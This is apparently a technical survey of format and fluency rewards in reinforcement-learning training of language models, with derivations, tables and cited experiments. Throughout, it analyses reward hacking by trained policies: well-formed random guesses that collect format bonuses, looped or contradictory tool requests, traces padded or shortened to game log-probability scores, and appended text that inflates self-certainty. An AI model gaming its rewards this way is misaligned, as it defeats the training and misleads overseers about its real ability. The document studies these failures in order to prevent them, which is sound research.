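Most format checks are a few lines of code that look for fixed strings. A typical example comes from *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a method that mixes many prompt templates in one training run. Under one template, the model must put its reasoning between "think" tags and its answer between "answer" tags. Each of the four tags earns 0.25 if it appears exactly once and nothing otherwise. The check ignores the order of the tags because the policy learned the right order anyway. Partial credit lets rollouts differ in reward before any of them has the complete format. An all-or-nothing check would give every rollout zero at that stage and have no effect on the update.

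In mathematics, the final answer must usually appear in a box, drawn with a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. A check can test only for the box or also test its contents. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) clean up the answer and then use SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, to test whether it is a valid mathematical expression.

One way to check a tool call's format is to try to run the call. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos by requesting specific frames. A malformed request causes an error that ends the attempt, so the policy cannot earn the correctness reward.

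None of these checks tests the reasoning. A response with perfect tags, an empty trace and a guess in the box would pass.

### When the correctness reward is enough

The correctness reward often already checks format. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the default prompt for Qwen models in verl, a widely used training library, asks for a boxed answer, and verl's checker grades only what is in the box. The policy therefore has a reason to box its answer even without a format bonus.

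In two experiments, a correctness reward improved formatting about as much as a format reward did. When Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a correctness reward alone, the share of its MATH-500 responses in the right format rose from 87.3% to 95.0%. With a format reward alone, it reached 96.3%. In another experiment, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share of responses with a box rose from 60% to 100% under a correctness reward and to 94% under a format reward.

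A correctness reward teaches only the layout that its checker requires. A small open test from 2026 trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, with a prompt that asked for the final answer in tags. When the checker accepted the right number anywhere in the response, the share of responses with the tags fell from 39% to 6%. When it accepted only a tagged answer, the share rose from 42% to 89%. Lu and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. Their checker required only a boxed answer, and when they removed the format rewards, the policy left out the other tags that the templates specified.

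A separate format bonus is therefore useful when other software needs a layout that the checker ignores, or when the policy produces the required layout so rarely that it almost never earns the correctness reward. Suppose a policy solves 30% of problems but boxes only 5% of its answers. If solving and boxing are independent, 1.5% of rollouts earn the correctness reward, and only about a fifth of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one that does. If the policy boxed 60% of its answers, 96% of groups would contain at least one.

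### The well-formed guess

He et al. initially used a format reward but then dropped it. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the policy quickly stopped requesting frames, because answering at once, even at random, reliably earned the format reward, whereas every request risked an error and a reward of zero. They had already fine-tuned the model on 2,392 examples to teach it the request syntax, but this did not prevent the problem.

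A short calculation shows when such a guess pays. Let $g$ be the accuracy of an immediate guess, $v$ the probability that a real attempt stays well-formed, and $a$ the accuracy of attempts that do. If a malformed attempt earns nothing and the format bonus has weight $w$, guessing pays better whenever $g + w > v(a + w)$, which is the same as

$$w\,(1 - v) > v a - g$$

Suppose guesses are always well-formed and right 30% of the time, while 70% of real attempts are well-formed and 45% of those are right. Malformed answers earn nothing. Without a format bonus, a real attempt has a slightly higher expected reward than a guess, 0.315 against 0.30. With a bonus of 1, the guess earns 1.30 and the attempt 1.015. Any bonus above 0.05 favors guessing. If 95% of attempts were well-formed, the bonus would have to exceed about 2.5 to favor guessing. The exploit therefore depends less on the size of the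 bonus than on how much harder it is to follow the format in a real attempt than in a guess.

*What Broke & Why* describes a simpler case, in which a model received format rewards despite answering incorrectly, and recommends rewarding format only when the answer is correct.

He and colleagues also tried a bonus for making requests. When they gave it regardless of the answer, the policy repeated one simple request in a loop or packed several into a single turn, and its reasoning became repetitive. Giving the bonus only for correct answers stopped this, but the policy still sometimes settled on one stretch of video in its reasoning, requested a different one, and happened to answer correctly. A format check could not have caught these requests, because they were all well-formed. The final version gives zero reward to any attempt in which the request contradicts the reasoning.

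One run in the small open test rewarded only format, so guessing did not lower the policy's reward. The table compares this run with two others. Accuracy is the share of responses whose last number is the right answer.

| Training reward | Responses with tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Right number anywhere in the response | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
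| 0.7 × right number + 0.3 × format | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

The format-only policy ended up with perfect tags, but its accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. After 20 of the 100 steps, 97% of responses had the tags and accuracy was already down to 6%, probably because the policy had learned to write a tagged number without working it out. From then on, nearly every rollout earned the full reward, so the updates had almost nothing to correct. The combined reward avoided this, and its accuracy was only one point lower than when only the right number was rewarded. The test used one run per reward and a very small model, so that one-point difference means little, but chance is unlikely to explain the format-only policy's much larger drop.

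Training on format alone can also do little to improve accuracy. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts. Under a format-only reward, the model's reward grew 4.7-fold while its accuracy grew 1.1-fold. Each point of reward gained brought 0.17 points of accuracy, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that depended on the answer.

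### Format rewards that raise accuracy

In other experiments, a format-only reward raised benchmark accuracy almost as much as a correctness reward. Xin and colleagues trained six open models on 17,000 competition problems with each reward. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

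| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format reward only | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

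With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two runs improved together for the first 15 steps, and Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the gain in that phase to format. After 100 steps, the format-only run had barely improved further.

The DeepSeek model solved 1.0% of MATH-500 before training and 27.4% after training on format alone. A reward that ignores whether the answer is right can hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so its starting score must have greatly understated its ability. Xin and colleagues found more direct evidence of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled 64 responses per problem and counted a problem as solved if any was right. By this measure, the model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 before training, 94.0% after format-only training and 94.4% after training on correctness. Both rewards mainly made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

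Models that already follow instructions gain less. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a format-only reward as a baseline for six instruction-tuned models. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points on GSM8K, by 0.3 to 3.9 points on MATH-500, and by 2.4 to 11.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Before training, five of the six models scored below 25% on GPQA, worse than random guessing, which suggests that the grading program was missing some of their answers. Much of the GPQA gain therefore probably came from formatting.

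### Strict and lenient answer extraction

Measured accuracy depends on the answer extractor, the program that searches a response for a pattern and compares what it finds with the answer key. A strict extractor accepts one pattern, such as the contents of the last box, and marks the response wrong if that pattern is missing. A lenient extractor accepts the answer in several forms, or anywhere in the text. If a model solves 60% of problems but boxes only 70% of its answers, its measured accuracy under a strict extractor is about 42%. Training the model to box every answer raises the score to 60% without changing any of the answers.

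The small open test compared three extractors on 500 responses, using a judge model's reading as the standard. The extractor that accepted only tagged answers credited 31% of the right answers and almost never credited a wrong one. The extractor that accepted the right number anywhere in the response credited 96% of the right answers, but 30% of its credits went to wrong responses that contained the number in their working. Taking the last number in the response worked best, with 91% of the right answers credited and 4% of credits going to wrong responses.

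In one run, the training reward came from an extractor that accepts only answers inside the required tags. Accuracy measured by that extractor rose from 10% to 27%. Accuracy measured on the last number in the response rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, so most of the apparent gain came from the policy learning to use the tags. If a lenient extractor supplied the reward instead, a policy could earn credit by mentioning many numbers.

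Answer extraction can also hide a trained model's ability. In *RLAR* (2026), three policies trained with learned reward models put all their answers in a box, although the instructions for GSM8K required four hash signs before the answer. All three scored 0.00 on GSM8K. The paper calls this format hacking. The policies did ignore the instruction, but these scores don't show whether their arithmetic was right.

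Better formatting could account for about three quarters of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 from format-only training in the test by Xin and colleagues. Before training, 87.3% of the model's responses had a valid format and 61.7% were right. If only validly formatted responses can count as right, about 71% of the valid ones were right. Format-only training raised the share of valid responses to 96.3%, which would lift accuracy to 68% even if the reasoning stayed the same. Accuracy actually rose to 70.1%, a gain of 8.4 points. Under the correctness reward, it rose by 12.3 points, and by the same calculation less than half of that could come from formatting. Both estimates assume that the newly valid responses are right as often as the others.

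Some of this gain is real, though. Qwen2.5-Math models often end a response by repeating the same text, and such a response may never state an answer. This happens on about 40% of MATH-500 problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 7-billion one, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Only 60% of the smaller Qwen model's responses contained a boxed answer. The strict checker marked 36.0% of its responses right, and a judge model that ignored the box marked 35.8% right, so the checker had missed few right answers in the responses without a box. A format reward can help such a model finish its solutions, which benefits users even if the model is no better at mathematics.

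### The dispute over Qwen's gains

Layout may not be the only cause of these gains. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for boxing its answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from a correctness reward. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, reports a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards. Random rewards do not favor boxed answers, so something other than layout must have contributed.

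The review lists three competing explanations. GRPO's clipping may strengthen the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in code. The model may have seen the test problems in training, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. Or strong models may benefit from almost any reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors a version of the second explanation, in which random, format-only or wrong rewards push the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

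Results from Xin and colleagues suggest that neither clipping nor memorization fully explains the gains from format rewards. In one run without clipping, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a combined reward for format and length, and its average score still rose from 36.6% to 55.0%. The format-only model also improved on three sets of problems it is unlikely to have seen. Its average there rose from 5.2% to 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for the model trained with the correctness reward.

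According to the review, the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Developers should therefore test a format reward on more than one model family and on problems newer than the model.

### Separating layout from ability

Lyu measured how much of a reported gain comes from layout without training anything. The study takes a base model and the version that reinforcement learning produced from it, collects their responses to the same questions, and scores those responses twice. The first score comes from a public extractor. The second comes from one fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text, by the same rules for both models. If the trained model's gain is $g_{\text{rep}}$ by the public extractor and $g_{\text{fix}}$ by the fixed one, then

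$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

On a question about a runner's speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version gave the same answer as a boxed B. An extractor that reads only boxed answers marked the first response wrong and the second right. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor but 9.8 with a corrected one, so 68% of the original gain came from formatting.

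The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all trained on mathematics and tested on three sets of multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. Across 46 pooled comparisons, formatting accounted for 82% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 87%). Developers often take gains on such tests as a sign that training on mathematics improves reasoning in general.

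Training led the models to box more of their answers. Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 58% of the trained models' contained a box, compared with 27% of the base models'. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the base and trained models both boxed 96% to 97% of their answers, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. This agrees with the judge's results on MATH-500, where responses without a box rarely contained a right answer.

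The result could have been an artifact of Lyu's fixed extractor, so two language models each read 2,720 responses without being told which model wrote them. The format share was 77% when scored from their readings. The share also stayed high when the prompt included an instruction to box the answer, at 79%, compared with 86% without the instruction.

The measured gain depended heavily on the choice of public extractor. On the same ARC-Challenge responses, it was 30.6 points with two extractors that read only boxed answers, and 1.0 with an extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math project that also reads letters in the text. With one from OpenAI, which looks for a line beginning with "Answer:", the score fell by 1.8 points. Across all combinations of models, tests and prompts, the median difference between the highest and lowest measured gains was 15 points.

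Lyu got the 82% with prompts he chose and with box-reading extractors on tests whose developers don't use them, so it is not an estimate for published results. The paper that released most of the trained models used a script based on the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, for which the format share was 56%. Still, at least 13 of the 17 published results of this kind that Lyu surveyed came from a program that extracted answers from text, so they could contain the same error.

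The result may not hold for larger models either. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, the format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training could do little to improve its formatting. The base model's extraction rate is therefore a better guide to the risk than the 82%, and developers can measure it before training starts.

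### The case for simple bonuses

Lu and colleagues argue for a simple format bonus. Their reward adds a format score between 0 and 1 to a correctness score of 0 or 1, with equal weights and no condition linking them. In their experience, such sums often work best, while conditional rules and elaborate text patterns can reduce accuracy. For example, one rule gave the format reward only if fewer than 70 characters followed the boxed answer. They wanted to stop the model from writing gibberish after it had finished, but the rule caused early collapse and much lower accuracy.

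They blame rules that restrict the policy too much. GRPO's rescaling may have made this case worse, because when every answer in a group is right, the difference between 60 and 80 characters after the box could alone determine the advantages.

Their experiments also suggest that format rewards can stabilize training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,523 problems with 13 prompt templates, each paired with its own format reward. The model kept improving past 2,000 steps with the format rewards. When they were removed, accuracy was consistently lower, training collapsed at about 1,500 steps, and the policy went back to a single style of response. The variety of layouts may therefore have kept training stable, in which case a bonus for one fixed layout would not have the same benefit.

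Equal weights worked for Lu and colleagues but led the policy of He and colleagues to guess, probably because a real attempt put more of the format bonus at risk in the second case. Putting tags around a derivation is about as easy as putting them around a guess, and a missing tag loses only part of the bonus. A request for video frames can fail at every turn, and a failure loses the whole bonus. The 70-character rule is not evidence against rewarding format only when the answer is right, because that rule depended on the text after the answer and not on whether the answer was correct.

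### Choosing the check, its weight and when to drop it

Before adding a format bonus, a developer can sample a few hundred responses from the untrained model, using the training prompt, and record how often the layout appears, how often the extractor finds an answer, and how often a judge model finds one that the extractor missed. If the layout is already common, a bonus adds little. If the extractor misses many clearly stated answers, improving the prompt or extractor takes less work than training. The developer can also supply part of the layout. Lu and colleagues inserted the opening tag at the start of some responses, and the policy learned faster.

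If a format bonus still seems necessary, it should check only for the formatting that the software needs. Partial credit for each tag is suitable when the policy seldom completes the whole layout. Before training, the developer should test the check on correct answers with small variations in layout, which it should accept. The developer should also test it on an empty reasoning trace followed by a guess, to see how much reward that earns.

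The break-even condition for a well-formed guess then limits the weight. The developer can estimate $a$ and $v$ from the sampled responses, and $g$ by asking the model to answer at once, preferably on hard problems, where a real attempt has the smallest advantage. The weight should be well below

$$\frac{v a - g}{1 - v}$$

In the earlier example this limit is 0.05, which leaves almost no room for a bonus. Fine-tuning the model on well-formed examples first would raise $v$ and therefore the limit. When $v$ is close to 1 and real attempts do better than guesses, the limit is so high that the exact weight hardly matters. A small weight does not protect groups in which every answer is wrong, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the weight in those groups.

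The policy usually learns the format within a few dozen steps. Xin and colleagues put the format phase at about 15 steps, and compliance in the small open test reached 97% in 20. After that, the bonus affects only groups in which some rollout breaks the format. In those groups, GRPO's rescaling can penalize a right answer with a missing tag as heavily as a wrong answer. It is reasonable to drop the bonus once compliance has stayed above about 95% for several evaluations.

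If the checker accepts only answers in the required layout, the correctness reward should maintain compliance afterwards. If it accepts answers anywhere, compliance may fall, as it did in the run that ended at 6%. The developer can then keep the bonus or make the checker stricter. The threshold and the timing are inferences, since the experiments above kept their rewards fixed throughout each run.

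The developer can judge the result by training a second copy of the model on format alone. This run takes little compute because it levels off early. Its best score shows roughly how much of the main run's gain needed no information about the answers. Lyu also recommends three steps that require no training: naming the extractor used for every score, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, and scoring the same responses again with a second extractor.

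## Fluency rewards from a frozen reference model

A format check accepts nonsense if it is inside the right tags. A fluency reward is meant to catch this by scoring the wording itself, with higher scores for text that a frozen language model finds more probable. This requires no human ratings and only one pass through the frozen model, but probability is a loose proxy for readability. Depending on how the developer combines the token probabilities, a policy can raise its score by cutting its reasoning short or by padding it.

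### Log-probability and perplexity

A language model gives every token a probability based on the text before it. The probability of a whole trace is the product of these, which is far too small to work with for a long text, so developers add logarithms instead. For a trace $z$ of $\ell$ tokens written for prompt $x$, the log-probability under the reference model is

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

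where $z_{<t}$ is the part of the trace before token $t$. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. No token can contribute more than zero.

Dividing the sum by $\ell$ gives the average log-probability per token. The same number without its minus sign is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy:

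$$\text{perplexity}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\ell}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens in a text are, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw from 20 options. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty.

Developers can reward either the sum or the average of the log-probabilities that the frozen reference model assigns to the output's tokens. Rewarding low perplexity amounts to rewarding a high average, because perplexity falls whenever the average rises.

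### How the sum shortens traces and the average pads them

Suppose a policy writes a 200-token trace with an average log-probability of −0.5, then repeats its last few sentences. Language models assign high probability to text that repeats earlier text, so the repeated tokens might average −0.05, a probability of about 95% each.

| Trace | Tokens | Sum | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
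| Original | 200 | −100 | −0.5 | 1.65 |
| With 200 repeated tokens | 400 | −110 | −0.275 | 1.32 |
| With 1,800 repeated tokens | 2,000 | −190 | −0.095 | 1.10 |

The repetition lowers the sum from −100 to −110, so a summed reward discourages it. But it raises the average from −0.5 to −0.275, so an averaged reward encourages it, and more repetition raises that reward further.

A summed reward is a length penalty, because no extra token can raise the sum. With a weight of 0.0001, tokens that average −0.5 lower the reward by 0.05 per thousand, the same rate as the per-token penalty in the earlier break-even example. An ordinary length penalty is the same for every token, but this one is largest for surprising tokens, so the policy gains more by dropping an unexpected step than by dropping repetition. Deleting all 200 repeated tokens would raise the sum by 10, while deleting 20 tokens that average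 −3 would raise it by 60.

An averaged reward rises whenever the added tokens are more predictable than the trace so far. They don't have to be copies, since the policy could also restate the problem, recite a multiplication table or check a sum that was not in doubt. It can also raise the average by leaving out the hardest parts of the argument.

Under GRPO, a small weight on the fluency reward may not prevent padding with repetition. When every answer in a group is correct, the weight cancels, and a padded rollout can get a large advantage for its repetition alone.

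### The difference from a KL penalty

Many training runs already use the reference model's log-probabilities in a KL penalty, so a fluency reward can look like more of the same. For a given prompt, the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(z \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\right]$$

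where the expectation is over traces that the policy writes. The average of $-\log \pi(z \mid x)$ over those traces is the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of how varied its output is. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

A summed fluency reward is a KL penalty plus an equally weighted penalty on variety, so the policy can raise it by staying close to the reference model or by writing less varied text.

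For example, suppose that at some point in a trace the reference model continues with "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 40% of the time. A policy that keeps the same proportions has a KL divergence of zero, the minimum, and an expected log-probability of −0.67. Always writing "so" raises the expected log-probability to −0.51, which means the fluency reward favors dropping the less common word even though that moves the policy away from the reference model.

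Losing one synonym does no harm, but a trace contains thousands of word choices, and some of them are between different approaches to the problem. GRPO depends on this variety because it learns from the differences between rollouts in a group.

The two terms also differ at the start of training. If the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, the KL penalty has no effect on the first update because the divergence is already at its minimum. The fluency reward, by contrast, pushes the policy toward less varied text from the first step.

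### The best policy under both terms

The combined effect has an exact form. Let $R$ be the rest of the reward, $\gamma$ the weight on the summed log-probability and $\beta$ the coefficient of the KL penalty. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[R(x,z) + \gamma \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms in $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

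$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x) + \frac{R(x,z)}{\beta} - \log \pi(z \mid x)\right]$$

Up to a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)^{\,1 + \gamma/\beta}\;\exp\left(\frac{R(x,z)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Without a fluency reward the exponent is 1, and the best policy is the reference distribution reweighted by the reward. A fluency reward raises the exponent, which makes probable traces more probable and rare ones rarer.

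With the KL coefficient of 0.001 that DeepSeek-AI used, a fluency weight of 0.01 gives an exponent of 11, which turns a 60–40 split in the reference model into about 99–1.

An exponent above 1 favors bland text because there are few ways to write a stock phrase and many ways to write a real argument. Suppose the reference model gives half its probability to one stock sentence and spreads the other half evenly over 100 versions of a useful step, at 0.5% each. If all of them earn the same reward $R$, a KL penalty alone leaves the split even. With $\gamma = \beta$, the exponent is 2. The stock sentence has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and the 100 versions together have 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025, so the policy writes the stock sentence 99% of the time. The exponent also favors repetition, since there is only one way to copy a sentence exactly.

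Correctness can outweigh this pressure, but only if a rare step improves the chance of a right answer enough. Suppose a solution needs an unusual substitution with probability 0.001 under the reference model, where a routine step has probability 0.5, so their log-probabilities differ by 6.2. At a fluency weight of 0.01, the substitution raises the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 6 percentage points. On a hard problem, a substitution that raises the success rate from 2% to 6% would therefore lower the expected reward. If every rollout in a group is wrong, GRPO's updates favor the most predictable one and make unusual attempts less likely.

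The formula can also be written as

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) \propto \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,z)}{\beta + \gamma}\right)\right]^{(\beta+\gamma)/\beta}$$

The expression in brackets is the best policy under a stronger KL penalty of $\beta + \gamma$ and no fluency reward. The outer exponent sharpens this policy, much as a low sampling temperature would. A developer who wants text closer to the reference model can raise the KL penalty, and one who wants less random text can lower the temperature at inference. Both changes are easier to control than a fluency reward, and lowering the temperature is reversible.

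For an averaged reward, the exponent is $1 + \gamma/(\beta\ell)$, so it depends on the length of the trace. In the padding example, 200 repeated tokens raise the average by 0.225 but make the trace $e^{10}$ times less probable under the reference model. At the optimum, the padded trace becomes more likely than the original once the fluency weight $\gamma$ exceeds about 44 times the KL coefficient $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.001, a $\gamma$ of 0.05 is enough.

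These formulas describe the optimum of the stated objective, which GRPO only approximates. GRPO averages its KL penalty over tokens and divides the rewards, but not the KL penalty, by the group's standard deviation, so the effective ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ changes from group to group. Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps, would make the sharpening worse if the same model also scored fluency. If training converged between replacements, an exponent of 2 would grow to 4 and then 8.

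### Log-probability rewards in practice

Very little direct evidence exists on how a fluency reward affects a reasoning model. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with an added reward for the trace's log-probability under a frozen model, then compare accuracy, length and readers' ratings. The closest experiments used the policy itself to score text, left out the correctness reward or used tasks without reasoning traces.

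The best-known runs come from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Intuitor, a method that trains a model on mathematics problems without using their answers. Intuitor rewards self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution. For comparison, the researchers replaced self-certainty with log-probability in two runs.

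Both failures that the padding example predicts have occurred in training. When the reward was the summed log-probability, Qwen2.5-3B's response length and accuracy both fell sharply. When it was the per-token average, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote overlong responses and its performance got worse.

However, in both runs the current policy scored its own text, rather than a frozen model scoring it. When a policy scores its own text, the expected log-probability is minus its entropy, so the reward no longer pulls the policy toward a reference model and only pushes it toward less varied text. The policy can then raise its score by becoming more confident in whatever it already writes, which would not work with a frozen scorer. The effects on length should carry over to a frozen scorer, since they come from adding or averaging log-probabilities, which are never positive.

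The runs also had no correctness reward to maintain accuracy, and they used different models. Qwen2.5-1.5B often produced repetitive nonsense before training and solved only 0.2% of GSM8K, so its long outputs may be partly due to the model as well as the reward.

Zhao and colleagues also rewarded low entropy directly to test the pressure toward less varied text. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up repeating the same character whatever the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model at first matched Intuitor's accuracy, but its accuracy then fell steadily as its responses got longer. Other researchers have improved reasoning with similar rewards, so the damage probably depends on how repetitive the model is at the start and how long training lasts.

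### What happens when the scorer is frozen

In another run, Zhao and colleagues did use a frozen scorer, but it measured self-certainty rather than log-probability. Around step 100, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen model's predictions were very confident on this extra text, which raised the average self-certainty of the response. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. A filter for repeated phrases would probably have missed this padding exploit, because the added problem was not a copy of anything in the response.

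The exploit did not appear when the current policy did the scoring, and the researchers concluded that updating the scorer prevents it. Their other results make this doubtful. The log-probability runs also used an up-to-date scorer and still failed. When the researchers first applied Intuitor to a 7-billion-parameter model, the model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and training made it more common. The researchers stopped this with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per problem.

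They also tried adding self-certainty to a correctness reward. With the two advantages weighted equally, the model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 and 81.7% on GSM8K, compared with 63.6% and 83.6% for correctness alone. The self-certainty term did little harm in this run but brought no benefit.

A closer match to a fluency reward appears in Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, where the reward is the average log-probability of the output under a frozen copy of the original model. The tasks involve no reasoning traces. Llama models translate English into glosses, which are written labels for signs in a sign language, or assign topics to abstracts, or extract names from sentences. A grammar restricts the output to valid labels and layouts. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after training on log-probability alone, with a KL penalty of 0.02:

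| Task | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language glosses | 34.2 → 45.6 | 62.8 → 64.8 | 61.1 → 68.1 |
| Topics of abstracts | 38.4 → 28.8 | 44.2 → 43.7 | 47.8 → 51.3 |
| Names in sentences | 43.5 → 59.7 | 68.1 → 78.7 | 75.2 → 86.1 |

Seven of the nine scores rose, so a reward for probable text does not always do damage. One likely reason for the gains is that the untrained models chose one token at a time, and the grammar often forced them to finish a label to which they assigned very low probability. Beam search avoids this by keeping several candidates and returning the most probable. On the names task, beam search with the untrained models scored 59.0, 81.9 and 85.7, close to the scores after training. The reward seems to have trained the models to produce outputs that a better search would have found without training.

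The outputs also became less informative, as the theory predicts. After training, the smallest model left empty 23.7% of the fields that needed a name on the names task, up from 8.6%. An empty field is always valid and easy to predict. The overall score still rose by 16 points, so a developer who looked only at the score would have missed the change.

In one gloss translation example, the reward barely distinguished a poor output from the correct translation. Beam search produced an output with the generic label X in place of three content words. Its average log-probability was −1.02, close to the correct translation's −0.98, but it scored only 11 out of 100 for overlap with that translation.

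Tuccio and colleagues address this with a second reward, the log-probability of the input given the output. An output full of generic labels makes the original sentence hard to reconstruct, so it gets a low reward. With equal weights on the two rewards, every model improved on every task. Models trained on the reconstruction reward alone failed in other ways, such as filling fields with the wrong names. For reasoning traces, the nearest equivalent is the reward that Anwar and colleagues used to make traces easier to monitor. It is high when a trace makes the model's own output predictable.

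These results are weak evidence about long traces. In two of the three tasks, the output could not exceed 128 tokens and the grammar fixed its layout, which left almost no room for padding. The training also scaled each reward by a constant measured beforehand instead of dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, so small differences in fluency could not produce full-sized advantages.

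### Human ratings of fluency

The main argument for using log-probability is that it can agree well with human judgment. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences that four automatic methods had written for short stories. The sentences' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their average log-probability under a language model.

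The sentences had not gone through reinforcement learning, but three of the four methods still optimized them by editing the text to raise its average log-probability and meet another goal, such as making a particular next word more likely. That other goal often pushes the text toward gibberish. The ratings covered the full scale, from incoherent to natural, and over such a wide range more probable text is usually better.

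A fluency reward pushes a policy past the natural end of that scale. Graham and colleagues note that very low cross-entropy often means that the text repeats the same word, so in their main comparisons they keep only outputs between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing. The original trace in the padding example, at 0.5, is already far below that range. A model's own writing is generally much more predictable to it than human writing is. The correlation is therefore little reassurance about the range in which a fluency reward would operate.

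They also warn that cross-entropy favors generic sentences and depends on the model used to compute it, and that most fluency measures of this kind correlate poorly with human judgment. The 0.94 may be high partly because the sample included so much broken text.

A developer who still wants a log-probability term could stop paying for fluency above a set level:

$$R_{\text{fluency}}(x,z) = \min\left(\frac{1}{\ell}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x),\; c\right)$$

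Here $c$ is the average log-probability of traces that people have found readable. If $c$ is −0.5, the padded trace in the example gets the same reward as the original. The cap is an untested idea based on the padding example. A policy could still pad a garbled passage to raise its average log-probability to the cap.

### Rewards for making the answer likely

Some methods use log-probability for a different purpose. They reward a trace for making the known answer more probable:

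$$R(x,z) = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

Here $a^*$ is the reference answer from the training data. This is not a fluency reward, because it never scores the wording of the trace. A garbled trace earns full reward if it makes $a^*$ highly probable. In most versions, the policy itself computes this probability, so the scorer changes during training.

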